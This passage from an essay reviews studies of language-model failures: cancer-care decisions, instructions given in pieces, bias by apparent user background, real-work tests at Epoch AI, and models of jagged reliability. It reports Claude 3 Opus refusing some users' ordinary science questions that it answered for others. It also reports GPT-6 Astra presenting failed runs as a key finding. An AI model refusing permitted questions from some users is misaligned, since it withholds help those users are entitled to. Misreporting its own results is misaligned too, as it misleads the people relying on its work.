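These figures also come from a structured test, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests accounts for some of the failures. Real users' medical records could establish how often the advice does harm, but they would rarely show how the model would have answered a better question.

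### The right step in the reasoning but not in the decision

Sometimes a model writes out the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it in its answer. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to make 2,005 decisions about cancer care. They took 1,586 of these from American treatment guidelines and the rest from published reports of colorectal cancer cases. Each model had to give its reasoning and a decision, and a program that used no AI compared both with the reference answer.

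In 3.1 to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning included the right next step but the program did not mark the decision correct. Zhang and colleagues call this a knowledge-to-action gap and conclude that these are failures to decide rather than gaps in knowledge. This measure relies on what the models wrote, unlike the probe that picked out hazards in patients' messages.

But a model can mention the right step without knowing that it is right. If it lists three treatments and can't tell which one suits the patient, it will often have mentioned the correct one. That would explain why the gap was largest in cautious models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-Plus at 9.1%, and smallest in Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3.1%, which committed to an answer more readily and was often wrong. Two oncologists agreed with 93% of the program's verdicts in a sample, but they did not check whether the reasoning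 had identified the step as the right one.

The paper is also inconsistent about the right decision for 920 items. It describes them as requiring a choice between permitted treatments, but elsewhere counts them among the items where the model should ask for more information before acting. In one typical case of the gap, a model named the correct treatment among several the guideline allowed, then asked for more information instead of choosing. If asking was right for these items, some of the supposed failures to act were sensible.

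Even taken at face value, the gap explains few of the errors. Qwen got roughly 69% of all items wrong or only partly right, so the 9.1% accounts for about one in eight of its failures. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share is about one in 27.

The models all failed to fully solve the same 42.1% of items. Many of these items required moving the patient's case to another part of the guideline, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to poor judgement about which line of reasoning applies. The models could equally have lacked knowledge of how the guideline is organised. Asking them directly about each cross-reference would reveal whether they did.

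### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Users often leave out details at first and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects 15 models. The researchers split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into parts. In one instruction, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. A second model, playing the user, first asked only how long it would be before Jay was ready for his snowball fight, then revealed at most one further detail per message.

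The researchers compared this with giving the whole instruction at once, and with giving all the parts at once as a list. The list shows whether the splitting itself lost information. Here are the average scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study:

| Task | Whole instruction | All parts as a list | One part at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
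| Querying a database | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calling software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Describing a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summarising documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the models got the parts of a task one at a time, but by only about 5% when they got the parts as a list. The models therefore had the ability and the information to do most of these tasks. They also had more chances to succeed when the parts came one at a time than when they got everything at once, because a correct attempt at any point ended the conversation as a success.

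Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and split the loss in two:

aptitude = the score that only the best 10% of runs exceed

unreliability = aptitude − the score that only the worst 10% of runs fall below

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly lose reliability, not ability.

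The measures exaggerate that contrast. Four of the six tasks are scored as right or wrong, 100 or 0. Suppose a model's chance of solving a task falls from 95% to 60%. Its ten runs will usually include at least two successes and at least two failures. The successes keep its aptitude at 100, while the failures raise its unreliability from near zero to 100. The whole loss counts as unreliability, whatever caused it. High aptitude here means much the same as high pass@k.

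A follow-up experiment gives better evidence of what goes wrong. When the simulated user restated every detail in one message at the end of a conversation, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%. But it scored 90.9% when it got the same details with no conversation before them, so something in the earlier messages was still lowering its score.

Laban and colleagues blame early answers based on guesses, which the models then rely on too much. A model that answers after being told only that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60 will say three hours. When it is then told that eight melt each hour, it has to change its answer to five hours. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which may be why two models trained to think before answering, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Removing the randomness from sampling didn't solve the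 problem. GPT-4o's good and bad runs were still about 30 points apart, compared with three when it got the whole instruction at once.

The models in that study are old, but Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models still do worse when details arrive over several messages. They trained smaller models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to respond to such a conversation as the same model would respond to the full instruction given all at once. After training, the models scored 92 to 100% as high in conversation as they did on full instructions. No stronger model supplied the answers, which is good evidence that the models already had the ability and that spreading the details over a conversation had kept them from using it.

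Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, agree that the models don't lack ability, but they attribute the failures to the model misjudging what the user means rather than to simple unreliability. That is plausible for the opening message about Jay, since a person who sends only that message might want a rough guess. It fits less well with the restated instructions, because GPT-4o still did worse when nothing about the user's wishes remained unclear.

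Laban and colleagues think their results understate the problem, because real users don't give exactly one detail per message and may never provide them all. The Oxford medical study supports this view. Patients played by a model found a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with at most 34.5% for human participants. But people can also notice a bad answer and start again, which the simulated users in Laban and colleagues' experiments never did.

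### Who seems to be asking

A model's answer can also depend on what it has been told about the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short invented biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, fluency in English and country. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B tended to do worse when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English, and worst when it described both.

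Some of the loss came from refusals. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused some users' questions on subjects such as nuclear power and anatomy but answered the same questions correctly for other users.

Because only the biography changed, the experiment isolates the effect of who seems to be asking. Real conversations can't isolate it, because a person who writes less fluent English may also describe the problem less fully, ask about different things or misread the reply. Worse results for such users therefore wouldn't show that the model treated them differently. However, few people introduce themselves with a paragraph about their schooling. The models tested are also from 2024, and newer ones would need to be tested separately.

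### Work that has no answer key

Benchmarks mostly use tasks that a program can grade, but much paid work has to satisfy the person who asked for it. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best in the first round, with work that met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models met the standard, including the two that top the group's index of benchmark scores.

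In the first round, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that looks like a failure to use what it knew. It ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. GPT-6 Astra surely knew that a model cut off early can't answer, though this is an inference, since nobody asked it. A person planning the same experiment in a hurry might well make the same mistake.

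Most of the weaknesses are harder to classify. Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart. It may have lacked knowledge of what makes a chart clear, or it may have had that knowledge and not applied it. A separate question, such as which of two charts is easier to read, would help distinguish these possibilities.

The results show that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of one employer's standard, but they don't precisely measure anything broader. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a few of them can change the average a lot. Epoch AI also dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps the test useful, but it makes the score a poor estimate of how much of the group's work AI can handle.

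### Average quality and local reliability

Someone deciding whether to use a model usually knows how good it is on average, but needs to know whether it will get this particular task right. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, turns this problem into an economic model. Tasks lie along a line, and the right answer moves up and down irregularly from one point to the next. The AI knows the answer at scattered points and makes the best possible estimate in between. If two known points are a distance L apart, the expected squared error at distance x from the first is:

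error = σ² × x × (L − x) / L

Here σ² measures how irregular the right answers are. The error is zero at both known points and largest halfway between them, and its average over the gap grows in proportion to L.

Users encounter more error than they would expect from the average gap, because more tasks fall within long gaps than short ones. Bus passengers often wait longer than a timetable suggests for the same reason. If the intervals between buses alternate between 5 and 15 minutes, the average is 10, but three-quarters of passengers who arrive at random do so during a 15-minute interval. When the known points are scattered at random, the gap around a randomly chosen task is on average twice as long as the average gap.

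A bigger AI system knows more points, so its average error falls. The unevenness remains because the points are still scattered at random. About 41% of tasks fall in gaps more than twice the average length, however many points there are.

Knowing where the system works can therefore be worth more than higher average accuracy. Suppose a right answer saves a user $10 and a wrong one costs $50, and the system is right 99% of the time on half of the tasks and 60% on the other half. A user who can't tell the two kinds of task apart would lose an average of $2.30 per task and shouldn't use the system at all. One who can will use it only for the first kind and gain an average of $9.40 per task. Gans shows that learning where a system is reliable can be slow, which limits how quickly users benefit from better models.

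A second paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), examines when a benchmark misleads an organisation. A benchmark understates the losses if the organisation mostly uses the AI for the tasks it handles worst. Suppose an AI makes errors on 2% of routine letters and 20% of contracts. Its error rate will be 11% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but about 18% at a law firm whose work is nine-tenths contracts and one-tenth letters. Gans recommends that providers report results for each category of task, so that buyers can weight them by their own use.

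That advice would help with failures that depend on a task's subject, but less with the inconsistency in the Oasis example. In Gans's first model, the AI is always right at known points and makes errors only between them. A language model can state a fact correctly in response to one prompt and get it wrong in response to another because the question is reversed or an irrelevant passage is included. A firm could find its AI 98% reliable on letters and still have the AI fail on a letter whose facts the AI had stated correctly the day before.
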